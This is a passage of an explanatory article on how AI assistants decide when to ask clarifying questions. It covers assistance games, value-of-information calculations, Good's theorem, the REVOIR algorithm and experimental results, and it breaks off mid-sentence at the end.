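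| Guess the filling and bake at once | 5 steps | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then bake | 10 steps | 1 | 0.35 |
| Make the crust, wait, ask, then fill | 7 steps | 1 | 0.48 |

An agent that must finish learning before it acts can choose only the first two plans. The third plan is better because, before the answer arrives, the robot does work that will be useful whatever the answer is.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a general version of this situation, in which the agent will learn the true reward at a known time t and can't learn anything about it sooner. The best behaviour before time t maximises

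expected reward before t + γᵗ × (average over θ of V(sₜ; θ))

Here V(sₜ; θ) is the most reward the agent could still collect from the state sₜ it has reached, once it knows θ. The first term favours whatever looks good on average now, and the second favours states from which the agent could still do well under many different rewards.

If the robot in the pie example can't finish a pie before it learns what Alice wants, the second term determines which action is best. The robot should leave the crust plain, because filling it with apples would rule out the other two pies. For the same reason, it shouldn't throw away the cherries to make room on the counter. The paper uses this reasoning to explain why an agent that is unsure of its goal should avoid side effects, such as breaking or using up things that might turn out to matter.

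In the model, the human reports only the true reward. If the answer might be wrong or might never come, the agent gains less by keeping its options open.

### Questions that can wait

Shah's next example is a new household robot that begins by trying to learn all of θ. It asks what time its owner likes to have dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour the owner would paint the house, and where the owner would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions bear on θ, since the owner presumably has preferences even about hiding places. A person wouldn't ask about hiding places because an alien invasion is so unlikely. But judging what is likely to happen is part of planning, and in the two-module design a separate module does the planning.

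An agent that learns and acts under one policy can wait to ask about aliens until there is some sign of them. This can save the human a lot of trouble. Suppose there are 100 situations in which the agent would need an answer, and each has a 2% chance of coming up. Asking about each situation only when it comes up takes two questions on average, compared with 100 if the agent asks about all of them in advance.

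Some reward learners are more selective. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a method that chooses questions to help find a good policy, rather than trying to learn the whole reward function equally well. It did significantly better than earlier methods in simulated driving and movement tasks. A designer can therefore use reward learning and still prevent the question about aliens.

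If a robot that has to ask in advance skips the 100 unlikely questions, about two of those situations will still come up, and it will have to guess what to do. A robot that can ask later avoids guessing only if the human is available when the need arises. If it finds a water leak while its owner is on a plane, it would have been better off asking beforehand.

### Helping with a task already under way

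In the last example, the robot doesn't ask anything. It starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is almost certainly welcome. When it notices Alice starting to collect the ingredients for a pie, it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

Alice is baking, not trying to tell the robot anything, and her actions change the kitchen as well as the robot's belief. The example therefore falls outside the communicative games that are equivalent to reward learning. In the diagram of an assistance game, the arrow from the human's action to the next state of the world represents her effect on the kitchen.

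Shah acknowledged on TalkRL that a reward learner could learn to do this over several episodes. It could watch Alice make an entire cake from scratch and help her the next time. An assistant can help with the cake she is making now if it knows enough about kitchens and what people tend to want in them to be fairly confident that its help is useful.

Shah also said that the paper sets out the mathematics and discusses agents that are optimal under it, but not how to build them. The examples therefore show what an ideal agent would do in this arrangement. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a trained system would learn to behave this way.

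### Questions that nobody programmed

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained agents that learned to ask without any built-in questions. They placed two artificial players, the agent and a stand-in for the human, on a small grid containing two kinds of object. Only the stand-in knew which kind to collect. Both players gained a point for each object of the right kind collected and lost a point for each of the wrong kind. At each of an episode's ten steps, both players could move one square or stay where they were, and they could communicate only through these actions.

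The two players trained together over many episodes, each with a new task. Neither saw any rewards until the episode ended, so the agent had to learn from the stand-in's behaviour. The agent's neural network had a memory that lasted for one episode, but it had no explicit belief about θ and no instructions for interpreting its observations.

In the simplest experiment, the grid had 25 squares and ten objects, and both players could see all of it. The researchers also ran a version in which every move by the stand-in cost 0.4 points. These are the average scores on tasks that the players had not met in training:

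| Who plays | Moves are free | Stand-in pays to move |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Stand-in with an agent that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Stand-in with the trained agent | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Stand-in with an agent that is told the target | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When moving carried a high penalty, the stand-in made very few moves and the agent earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. The agent could infer what to collect from a single move by the stand-in, or from the stand-in staying still.

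The next experiment limited each player's view to the neighbouring squares and put the objects around the edge of the grid, so the agent had to make an effort to get information. It learned to walk alongside the stand-in until the stand-in made a revealing move, and then go off to collect objects by itself.

Questions and answers appeared in an experiment on a small L-shaped grid with a single object. Here the agent knew the target in half of the episodes, and the stand-in couldn't tell which half. Every move by the stand-in cost 0.1, so it was wasteful to give the agent information that it might already have. The players settled on a routine:

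1. An agent that doesn't know the target moves to where the stand-in can see it.
2. The stand-in moves until it can see the object.
3. If the agent should collect the object, the stand-in takes one more step towards it. Otherwise it stays where it is.

The agent's move works as a question because the stand-in can tell from it that the agent needs help. The agent earned an average of 0.5 points per episode, which is what it would get by always choosing correctly if the object was worth collecting half the time. The stand-in's moves subtracted 0.1, leaving a joint score of 0.4. The world was tiny, with eight possible tasks, and the players had seen all of them in training. The result shows that a shared reward can be enough to produce a question, but not that the agent could ask one in an unfamiliar situation.

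In the final experiment, ten people took the stand-in's place. They played a fruit-collecting game on a full-sized grid, 20 times with a trained agent and 20 times alone. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the agent, a statistically significant improvement. The agent and its original partner scored 4.6.

Woodward and colleagues traced the gap to the 12% of games in which the agent misunderstood the person and collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the other games, people and agents scored 4.7 together, about as well as the original pairs. The agents sometimes misread people because each had learned the habits of one partner. In the experiment with a limited view, for example, each pair tended to make its first move in the same direction every time, but the direction differed between pairs, so a new partner would not know what the move meant. Woodward and colleagues suggested training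 each agent with many partners. They did not try the question-and-answer routine with people, who might well not have recognised the agent's move as a question.

### Why feedback on single replies discourages questions

The agents in these experiments learned to ask because they were trained on the reward from the whole episode. The benefit of a question comes later, when the agent uses the answer. If training scores each reply separately, the agent may never get credit for that benefit.

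Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short speech for Sam's party. The chatbot thinks there is a 60% chance it is a birthday party and a 40% chance it is a retirement party. The right speech is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one is worth nothing. Having to answer a question reduces that value by 0.1. If the user gives up after a wrong speech, guessing that it is a birthday has an expected value of 0.6, while asking first has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the chatbot should ask.

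Now suppose a rater judges only the first reply, by how much it has helped so far. The speech still earns 0.6 on average, but the question earns −0.1, because the user has made some effort and has no speech yet. Training on these scores teaches the chatbot to guess. Judging only the first reply is the same as setting γ to 0 in the formula R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, which removes all rewards after the first reply.

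The rater may also be someone other than the user. A rater who assumes the party is for a birthday will think a birthday speech is exactly right and the question is unnecessary. The feedback then contains no sign that the request was ambiguous.

A rater scoring a single reply can instead think ahead and give the question credit for the better speech it will lead to. The score is then an estimate of how the conversation will turn out. Developers can also base the reward on the whole conversation or task. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a household agent for errands with vague instructions, such as bringing "the cup" when the user has a particular green one in mind. The agent can ask whether the cup is red or whether it is on the kitchen counter, but it has to bring the right cup with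 as few questions as possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue more broadly that assistance games avoid drawbacks of RLHF because they account for both the interaction between user and assistant and the assistant's uncertainty about the goal. They also criticise coding assistants that work by autocompletion, because they think an assistant should complement the user's actions, not merely predict them.

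### What it costs to join the phases

Separating reward learning from reward optimisation makes the computation easier. Fitting a reward model is a standard prediction problem, and optimising a known reward is standard reinforcement learning. An agent that does both at once has to plan for what it might learn along the way. If it may ask ten yes-or-no questions during a task, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the best way to continue could differ for each.

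This is one reason researchers have mostly studied small games. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier experiments used about ten or fewer possible values of θ, with simple goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their system, AssistanceZero, works in an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, far too many for an agent to list and update one by one. Woodward and colleagues avoided explicit planning by training a network, but most of their training runs became unstable once the players had to work from images.

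The joint arrangement also relies more on the agent's model of the human. An agent that plans around future answers must not only interpret what the human does but also predict when she will be available and how she will respond. If the robot is wrong about when Alice comes home, the crust may dry out on the counter, even if the robot would have understood her answer perfectly.

Before developers let an agent optimise a reward model, they can test the model on choices it was not trained on. They can also test an assistant with simulated people, but as the fruit-collecting game showed, an agent that understands its training partner may still misread a real person. If the agent is still learning during the task, it has a chance to correct the mistake. When Alice puts the egg beater back in the drawer because she is making an omelette, the robot can treat that as further evidence of what she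 wants.

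## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent that can ask at any point needs a rule for when to do so. A question takes up the human's time and delays the work, so the answer has to improve the result enough to make up for that. The size of the improvement is called the value of information. Decision theorists worked out how to calculate this value in the 1960s, and researchers now use it to decide when AI assistants should ask clarifying questions.

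### Calculating the value of an answer

Suppose an agent is tidying an office and finds a stack of papers. It believes with probability 0.7 that the human wants them filed, and with probability 0.3 that she wants them recycled. The right act earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. Filing is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and recycling is worth −4. If the agent has to act now, it should file the papers.

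In general, if b is the agent's belief and U(θ, a) is the reward from act a when the reward parameter is θ, acting now is worth

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If the agent asks a question first, each possible answer y would change its belief to some b_y. It doesn't yet know which answer it will get, so it averages over them, weighting each by its probability:

value of information = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

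*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to assistants built on language models. At each turn, the assistant calculates the value of several candidate questions and subtracts the cost of asking. If the highest result is positive, the assistant asks that question. Otherwise, it acts.

If the human's answer is always right, the agent will earn 10 whichever answer she gives. The question is worth 10 − 4 = 6, so asking is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 6. If the only cost is a delay of one step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the 10 shrinks to 9, so the cost is 1 and the agent should ask.

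The 6 also equals the chance of a mistake times the loss from making one, 0.3 × 20. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls this quantity expected regret and proposes that people decide in a similar way, asking when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full knowledge. No question about the papers can be worth more than 6, because the most an answer can do is remove all doubt about what to do with them.

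Real answers may be wrong. Suppose the human's answer is right 90% of the time, whichever act she wants. Bayes' rule gives:

| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Belief that the answer is right | Value of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "File them" | 0.66 | 95% | 9.09 |
| "Recycle them" | 0.34 | 79% | 5.88 |

The weighted average is 8, so the question is worth 4. If the answer is right with probability r, following it earns 20r − 10, which is more than 4 only if r is above 0.7. Below 0.7, the question is worth nothing because the agent should file the papers whatever the human replies.

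### Why a free answer cannot lower expected reward

If the agent asks but files the papers whatever the reply, asking doesn't change the average value of filing. With the 90% answer, filing is worth 9.09 after "file them" and −5.88 after "recycle them". Weighted by the probability of each reply, these values average 4, which is what filing was worth before the agent asked. This always holds, because the beliefs the agent might have after the reply, weighted the same way, average to its current belief.

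If the agent acts on the answer, it keeps its plan after "file them" and switches after "recycle them". Switching turns −5.88 into 5.88 and raises the average from 4 to 8. An agent can always keep to its original act, and it switches only if the answer makes another act look better. Its expected reward is therefore at least as high as if it had ignored the answer, both after each answer and on average over all the answers.

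The statistician I. J. Good published this argument, often called Good's theorem, in 1967. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved the result in a note he left unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another early version, which Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem assumes that asking leaves every act available and worth as much as before. If the recycling lorry drives off while the agent waits for a reply, the agent may have been better off guessing. An answer can also make an act worth less. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. If she first reads a plot summary that reveals the villain, she will prefer the biography and enjoy her evening less. Similarly, an agent that asks someone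 whether she would like a surprise party spoils the surprise.

The agent must also have an accurate model of how the human answers. Suppose it thinks her answers are right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. It will follow them expecting to earn 8, but will earn 2 on average, less than the 4 it would have earned without asking. This could happen if she is careless or if the question's wording pushes her towards one reply. Honesty matters for the same reason. Someone who gave the wrong answer 90% of the time would be just as useful as someone who gave the right answer 90% of the time, but only if the agent knew her answers were usually wrong.

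### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Some designers have the agent choose the question with the highest information gain instead, meaning the one that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 bit when it gives even odds to two possibilities. The agent's belief about the papers has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so a perfect answer has an information gain of 0.88 bits.

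Suppose the agent also doesn't know whether the human likes milk in her tea, and gives it even odds. The agent never makes tea, so the answer would not change what it does, and the value of the question is 0. But asking about the milk would gain one bit, more than asking about the papers, so an agent that chooses questions by information gain would ask about the milk first.

Information gain can also mislead an agent that asks about the right subject. If answers about the papers are right 70% of the time, asking about them gains 0.1 bits but is worth nothing, because the agent has no reason to change its plan whichever answer it hears.

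Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, argued in a 1966 essay that a measure of importance has to include the consequences of events as well as their probabilities (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Entropy comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which considers only probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information.

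His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company wins if it bids less than its rivals. Without more information, its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would add 1/96 to that, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, even though its range is only twice as wide, because the company can use it to decide whether to win the contract and at what price.

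The value of a question also depends on what the human wants the result for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should probably ask about the table.

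Another common rule is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, such as 80%. Dong and colleagues object that this ignores the stakes. If the papers were worth only 1 or −1, a perfect answer would be worth 0.6 instead of 6. A question that costs 1 would then not be worth asking, even though the agent is just as unsure as before. To test whether assistants adjust to the stakes, Dong and colleagues used a guessing game in which identifying an animal earns 1 and diagnosing a patient's illness earns 10.

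### Asking first or being corrected later

The agent's mistakes have been final so far. Suppose instead that the human notices any mistake and tells the agent to correct it, and that the wasted time reduces the reward by 2. Filing the papers would then earn 10 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, an average of 9.4.

| | Mistakes are final | Human corrects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | 9.4 |
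| Ask first, answer always right | 10 | 10 |
| Ask first, answer right 90% of the time | 8 | 9.8 |
| Asking pays if it costs less than (perfect answer) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Asking pays if it costs less than (90% answer) | 4 | 0.4 |

If the human can correct mistakes, the same question is worth a tenth as much, and the agent can act with less confidence. Suppose a perfect answer costs 1. If mistakes are final, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the human corrects every mistake at a loss of 2, the agent should never ask, because even at 50% confidence the expected loss from acting is only 1.

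The calculation depends heavily on whether the human notices mistakes. If she spots a misfiled stack with probability p, filing now is worth 4 + 5.4p. At p = 0.5 that is 6.7, and a perfect answer is worth 3.3, compared with 0.6 when she always notices. An agent that overestimates how often she will correct it will ask too little.

Some acts are also easier to undo than others. Suppose the odds are reversed, so that the human probably wants the papers recycled, and that recycled papers are shredded and can't be recovered. Recycling is worth 4. Filing is probably the wrong act, but the human can correct it, so it is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. The agent should file the papers and wait to see whether she objects. It then learns much of what it would have learned by asking, so a question is worth only 1.4. Telling the agent to stop, or switching it off, is a drastic correction of the same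 kind.

### The REVOIR algorithm

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier work on clarifying questions generally assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. Their algorithm, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), can also take later corrections into account. It runs on an existing language model without further training.

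It treats the conversation as an assistance game in which the human and the agent take turns, starting with the human's request. The state includes both the state of the world and the transcript so far. The agent can ask a question, reply to the request or act in the world, and the human can answer, correct the agent or end the conversation. The reward parameter θ is an ordinary-language description of the human's intent, such as "she wants to keep these papers for the audit".

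The shared reward is a score for the final result minus the costs of the interaction. These costs cover the human's effort in reading questions and writing answers, and the trouble caused by a wrong act. In one test, the user sets a word budget for messages. A message within the budget has no cost. Beyond the budget, the cost rises steadily with length, reaching 1 at twice the budget. With a 50-word budget, a 75-word answer has a cost of 0.5, half the highest score a result can earn.

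Finding the best policy for this game would mean planning over every possible conversation. REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, and the language model plays several parts. In the researchers' question-answering test, each turn goes as follows:

1. The model reads the conversation and proposes five hypotheses about what the human wants. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the algorithm rescales the scores into weights that add up to one.
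2. The model drafts a reply to the request and rates it under each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus any cost, is the expected reward from replying now. If the human can make corrections, the model also writes the correction that a human with each intent would give. The algorithm then adds the expected reward from trying again, minus the cost of the correction.
3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it writes the answer that a human with each intent would give, updates the weights, drafts a new reply and rates it. The weighted average, minus the cost of the question and the answer, is the value of asking that question.
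4. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the whole expected reward after an answer, not the improvement over acting now. In the filing example, the value of a perfect answer would be 10 by their definition, not 6. The decision is the same, because the agent subtracts the costs from this figure and compares the result with the value of acting now.

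In the filing example, the model proposes two hypotheses, "file" and "recycle", with scores that give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For each hypothesis, it simulates a human who wants that outcome and generates her answer to "Shall I file these or recycle them?" Each answer leads to the right act, so asking is worth 10 minus its cost. REVOIR compares that with the value of acting without asking, which is 4 if acting ends the conversation and 9.4 if the human can correct a mistake.

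The agent uses the scores in step 1 in place of Bayes' rule. In principle, it could use a language model to calculate the probability of the human's words under each hypothesis. But these probabilities also depend on irrelevant features such as typos and text length, so the researchers had the model output a score instead. The agent's belief is therefore only as good as the model's judgement, and it can't include an intent that the model never proposed.

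REVOIR also uses a shortcut to estimate the chance of a correction. It takes one minus the largest weight, on the assumption that an unsure agent will probably be wrong. In the filing example, this gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is exactly right. The shortcut works less well when one reply suits every hypothesis. Someone who asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* could mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. A reply that lists them all leaves nothing to correct, but with five equally likely hypotheses the shortcut puts the chance of a correction at 80%. The shortcut also leaves out how attentive the human is, so REVOIR can overrate acting when she is likely to miss mistakes.

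Good's theorem doesn't fully cover an agent like this, because it assumes that the agent picks the best of all its possible acts. REVOIR can pick only from what the language model drafts, and a poor draft can waste a good answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proved that a question still raises expected reward if the gain that an ideal agent would get from the answer is greater than

ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

Here D is the range of possible rewards and K is the number of drafts the agent chooses from. Each draft is within ε of the best possible act with probability at least 1 − δ. With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the ideal gain must exceed 0.335 if the agent writes one draft, but only about 0.052 if it writes five. The question-answering test used a single draft to save computation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a question with a smaller gain may still help.

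The researchers also built a version of REVOIR that targets information gain, by replacing the score for the result with log b(θ), which is high when the agent is confident of the human's true intent. This replacement shows that information gain would be the right target if the human benefits from the agent's knowing what she wants, whatever it then does. The ordinary version generally needed fewer questions than the information-gain version to give answers of similar or better quality.

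### What looking one step ahead misses

An agent using REVOIR repeats the calculation after every reply, so it can ask several questions in a row. But it judges whether each question is worth its cost by assuming it will act straight after the answer, so it skips questions that are worth asking only because of what it can ask next.

Suppose the agent in the office can ask only indirect questions, such as whether the human has opened the folder this year and whether the project is over. Each answer points to the right act 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. If one answer points to recycling, the agent's belief moves to even odds, so filing is still as good as recycling. Asking either question alone is therefore worth nothing.

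If both answers point to recycling, however, the agent becomes 70% sure that it should recycle. Recycling is then worth 4 and filing is worth −4, so switching gains 8. This happens 21% of the time, which makes the pair of questions worth 1.68. An agent that looks only one step ahead files the papers without asking, because neither question is worth anything on its own. One that looks two steps ahead asks the first question, then asks the second only if the first answer points to recycling, which happens 42% of the time. It asks 1.42 questions on average, so asking is worthwhile if each question reduces the reward by less than about 1.18.

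*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that extra observations never lower the value of information, but that their returns don't always diminish. An agent may need several pieces of evidence before it has reason to change its plan, so the last piece can be worth more than all the earlier ones. For measures with diminishing returns, always picking the best next observation achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the value of information.

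Howard's bidding example has a milder form of the same effect. Knowing both the company's costs and the lowest rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96. With both, the company can win every profitable contract and avoid every unprofitable one.

A question can also be useful because its answer helps the agent choose what to ask next. If the agent asks which project the papers belong to, the answer may leave the probability of filing unchanged at 70%. But the agent can then ask whether that project is over, and that answer could settle whether to file them. Pranav M R and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat the questions as a sequence. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* had already described choosing what to ask a user as a sequential decision problem, in which the system weighs the effort of asking against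 the quality of its final decision.

The computation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five questions and five simulated answers to each, one step means 25 possible exchanges and three steps mean 15,625, each requiring several calls to a language model. The problem is older than language models. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain that an exact calculation must consider every possible sequence of observations, which practitioners avoided by assuming they would make only one more. They proposed an approximation based on the statistics of large samples, which suits problems with many pieces of evidence better than a short conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is short-sighted and leave longer lookahead to future work.

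REVOIR also has limited ability to ask questions partway through a task. In a test on household cooking tasks, it asked all its questions before it committed to a plan. An agent that works in this order can't make Alice's pie crust before asking about the filling.

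## How well do today's systems ask?

Language models not specifically trained to ask questions tend to ask at the wrong times. Researchers have improved their performance by training them to ask better questions, or by adding a procedure such as REVOIR that decides when to ask. Most of the evidence comes from simulated users, usually other language models, and only a few studies have involved real people.

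### Models without special training

An assistant may need to ask about a user's preferences even when the task is clear. For example, a physiotherapist and a patient might ask the same question about back pain and need very different answers. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point with a similar example in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*. They cite an earlier test of leading models, in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences led to a response that suited the user less well than a generic one.

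More reasoning doesn't seem to make models better at asking questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it responds. The model could either answer or ask what the user meant. At the three highest levels, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The researchers suspect that models use the extra reasoning mostly to compose an answer, not to consider whether a question would help. They tested small, cheap models, so the largest current ones may behave differently.

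Models also have trouble taking into account the penalty for asking a question. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) told the small model Gemma 2 9B how many points it would lose for each question it asked. On trivia, it asked for clarification on about 67% of ambiguous queries, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won (the men's or the women's team), but also on 65% of clear ones. It asked more often when the penalty was higher. On queries about financial tables, it asked on only about 18% of the ambiguous ones and 5% of the clear ones, so the same model can ask too much in one task and too little in another.

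### Results from calculating the value of a question

REVOIR estimates the value of each question before asking it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared it with other methods on the ambiguous factual questions, using one language model to play the user and another to grade the answers. When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR was more accurate than the models that relied on ordinary reasoning. Two methods that aim to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

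The researchers then let the simulated user correct wrong answers. With a small Llama model, only REVOIR responded by reducing the total number of questions and corrections. The other methods asked more questions than before, even though the user would now correct their mistakes.

In the second test, the agent had to prepare a meal in a simulated household, such as an omelette for breakfast. The user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first, and the score was the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied.

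REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, and 56.0% for new users. The result for new users is the fairer test, because the prompt already contained the other users' preferences. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% and 49.5%, respectively. A competing model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR with examples.

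The researchers took the competing results from an earlier paper and reported REVOIR's results for the best of several ways of updating its beliefs, which favours REVOIR. But REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while its competitors could also ask along the way.

Even REVOIR left more than 40% of preferences unsatisfied, although asking questions in this test had almost no downside. Asking more often might not have helped, since an agent that always asked satisfied about six percentage points fewer preferences than REVOIR did with examples. An agent also has to choose useful questions and turn the answers into a suitable plan.

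### Training on how the conversation turns out

Feedback on single replies can discourage questions. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi addressed this in 2025 by simulating the turns that follow each reply. As Pranav M R and colleagues describe the method, several simulated users each interpret the same ambiguous request differently, and the training favours the clarifying question whose answers best help the model recover each interpretation. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the method assumes that the conversation ends once the assistant answers, so the assistant doesn't learn when it could rely on a later correction.

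CollabLLM, also from 2025, simulates longer stretches of conversation. Its reward combines task success, efficiency and how engaging the conversation is. It was tested with real users on writing tasks. However, training a model to collaborate in general may not teach it to discover a particular person's preferences.

Bose and colleagues included CollabLLM in a test of that ability. Each simulated user cared about two to four items from a much longer list of response features, such as humour or formal definitions. The assistant could ask about five features and then had to predict the user's whole profile. Another model used the prediction to write a response. In the table, 0% means the response suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100% means it suited the user as well as one based on the true profile.

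| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told to ask informative questions | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| CollabLLM | 20% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning on the final score | 71% | 76% | 71% | 55% |
| No questions, assumes average preferences | 73% | 74% | 82% | 72% |
| CAPE | 77% | 80% | 87% | 78% |

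CAPE, the researchers' own method, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE infers that formal definitions are probably welcome and may ask about those next. It updates its belief with Bayes' rule and chooses questions by how uncertain it is or how much information it expects to gain.

The row without questions gives the results of assuming that everyone has average preferences. In three of the four subjects, this worked better than five questions from the model trained by reinforcement learning. CAPE's five questions improved on it by only four to six percentage points. Most of CAPE's advantage over CollabLLM therefore comes from information about what other people tend to want, which CollabLLM was not given. In mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement learning asked every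 user the same questions, whatever they answered.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Pranav M R and colleagues found a way to produce requests with known gaps. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs and trained an assistant, the small model Qwen3-8B, as follows:

1. A language model splits the description into separate details, such as the colour of a car or a cat on the left. It hides between 1 and 15 of them and rewrites the rest as a short request.
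2. The assistant asks as many questions as there are hidden details. A simulated user who knows the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
3. The assistant writes its own description of the image. A judge checks how many of the hidden details it contains, and this share is the reward.

The assistant practised each request 32 times, and training reinforced the conversations that recovered more details than the average for that request. If the assistant could guess a detail without asking, it tended to get it right in all 32 conversations, which raised the average, so the guess earned no particular credit. Training therefore favoured questions that brought in new information.

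On new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its ability to guess. When the researchers let the trained assistant decide when to stop, it generally asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

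The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, committing to a plan before they collected the data. In each of the 456 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop or reached the limit of 15. Each person did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

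| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant's questions were longer, and so were people's answers. Participants read and wrote more in total but finished sooner. The last row compares the image generated from the final description with the one generated from the original request. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The gain nearly doubled but remained small, and the measure can't show whether people were happier with the result. The trained assistant had no clear advantage in rounds where people answered no questions or only one, which again suggests that it helped by asking.

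This is the strongest evidence here that practice with simulated users can improve the questions an assistant asks real people. The study didn't test how well the assistant chooses when to ask, because the assistant asked a question at every turn until the participant stopped. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. The study compared the trained model only with the same model before training.

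### Adjusting to the cost of asking

A driver may prefer a short question to a long answer, while someone in a hurry may prefer a guess. Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to adapt to such differences. For each query, it could guess what the user meant, answer several interpretations at once, or ask one clarifying question before answering. Its reward was

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

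Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt states the two penalties, α and β. Ignoring any change in the length of the answer, asking is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than α. For ambiguous queries about financial tables, always asking raised the untrained model's accuracy from 52 to 63. A question added about 10 points on average, which justifies asking when α is 2 but not when it is 20. For clear queries, always asking lowered accuracy from 72 to 69, so it was harmful even with α at 0.

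During training, one copy of the model played the user and another played the assistant. They held 192 conversations about each query, with varying penalties. For each pair of penalties, the researchers identified the strategy with the highest average reward and fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that used that strategy. Choosing by the average made the assistant less likely to learn from a lucky guess.

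The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty for asking rose, including at penalties not used in training. Averaged over all penalties, it asked for clarification on 43% of the ambiguous financial queries and 21% of the clear ones. Its accuracy on the ambiguous ones reached 66, higher than with always asking. On ambiguous trivia, accuracy reached only 20, up from 14 for an untrained model that always guessed. A clarifying question can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. In practice, an assistant would also have to work out the penalties for each user, which the researchers left for future work.

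A robot that helps the same person for several days can ask fewer questions as it gets to know them. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated household with ten simulated people, each with a personality and daily routines. Every simulated hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., the robot saw someone begin an activity and had to work out how to help. It could ask about the person's general intention, the specific help they needed, or both.

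The researchers' main version learned when to ask by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

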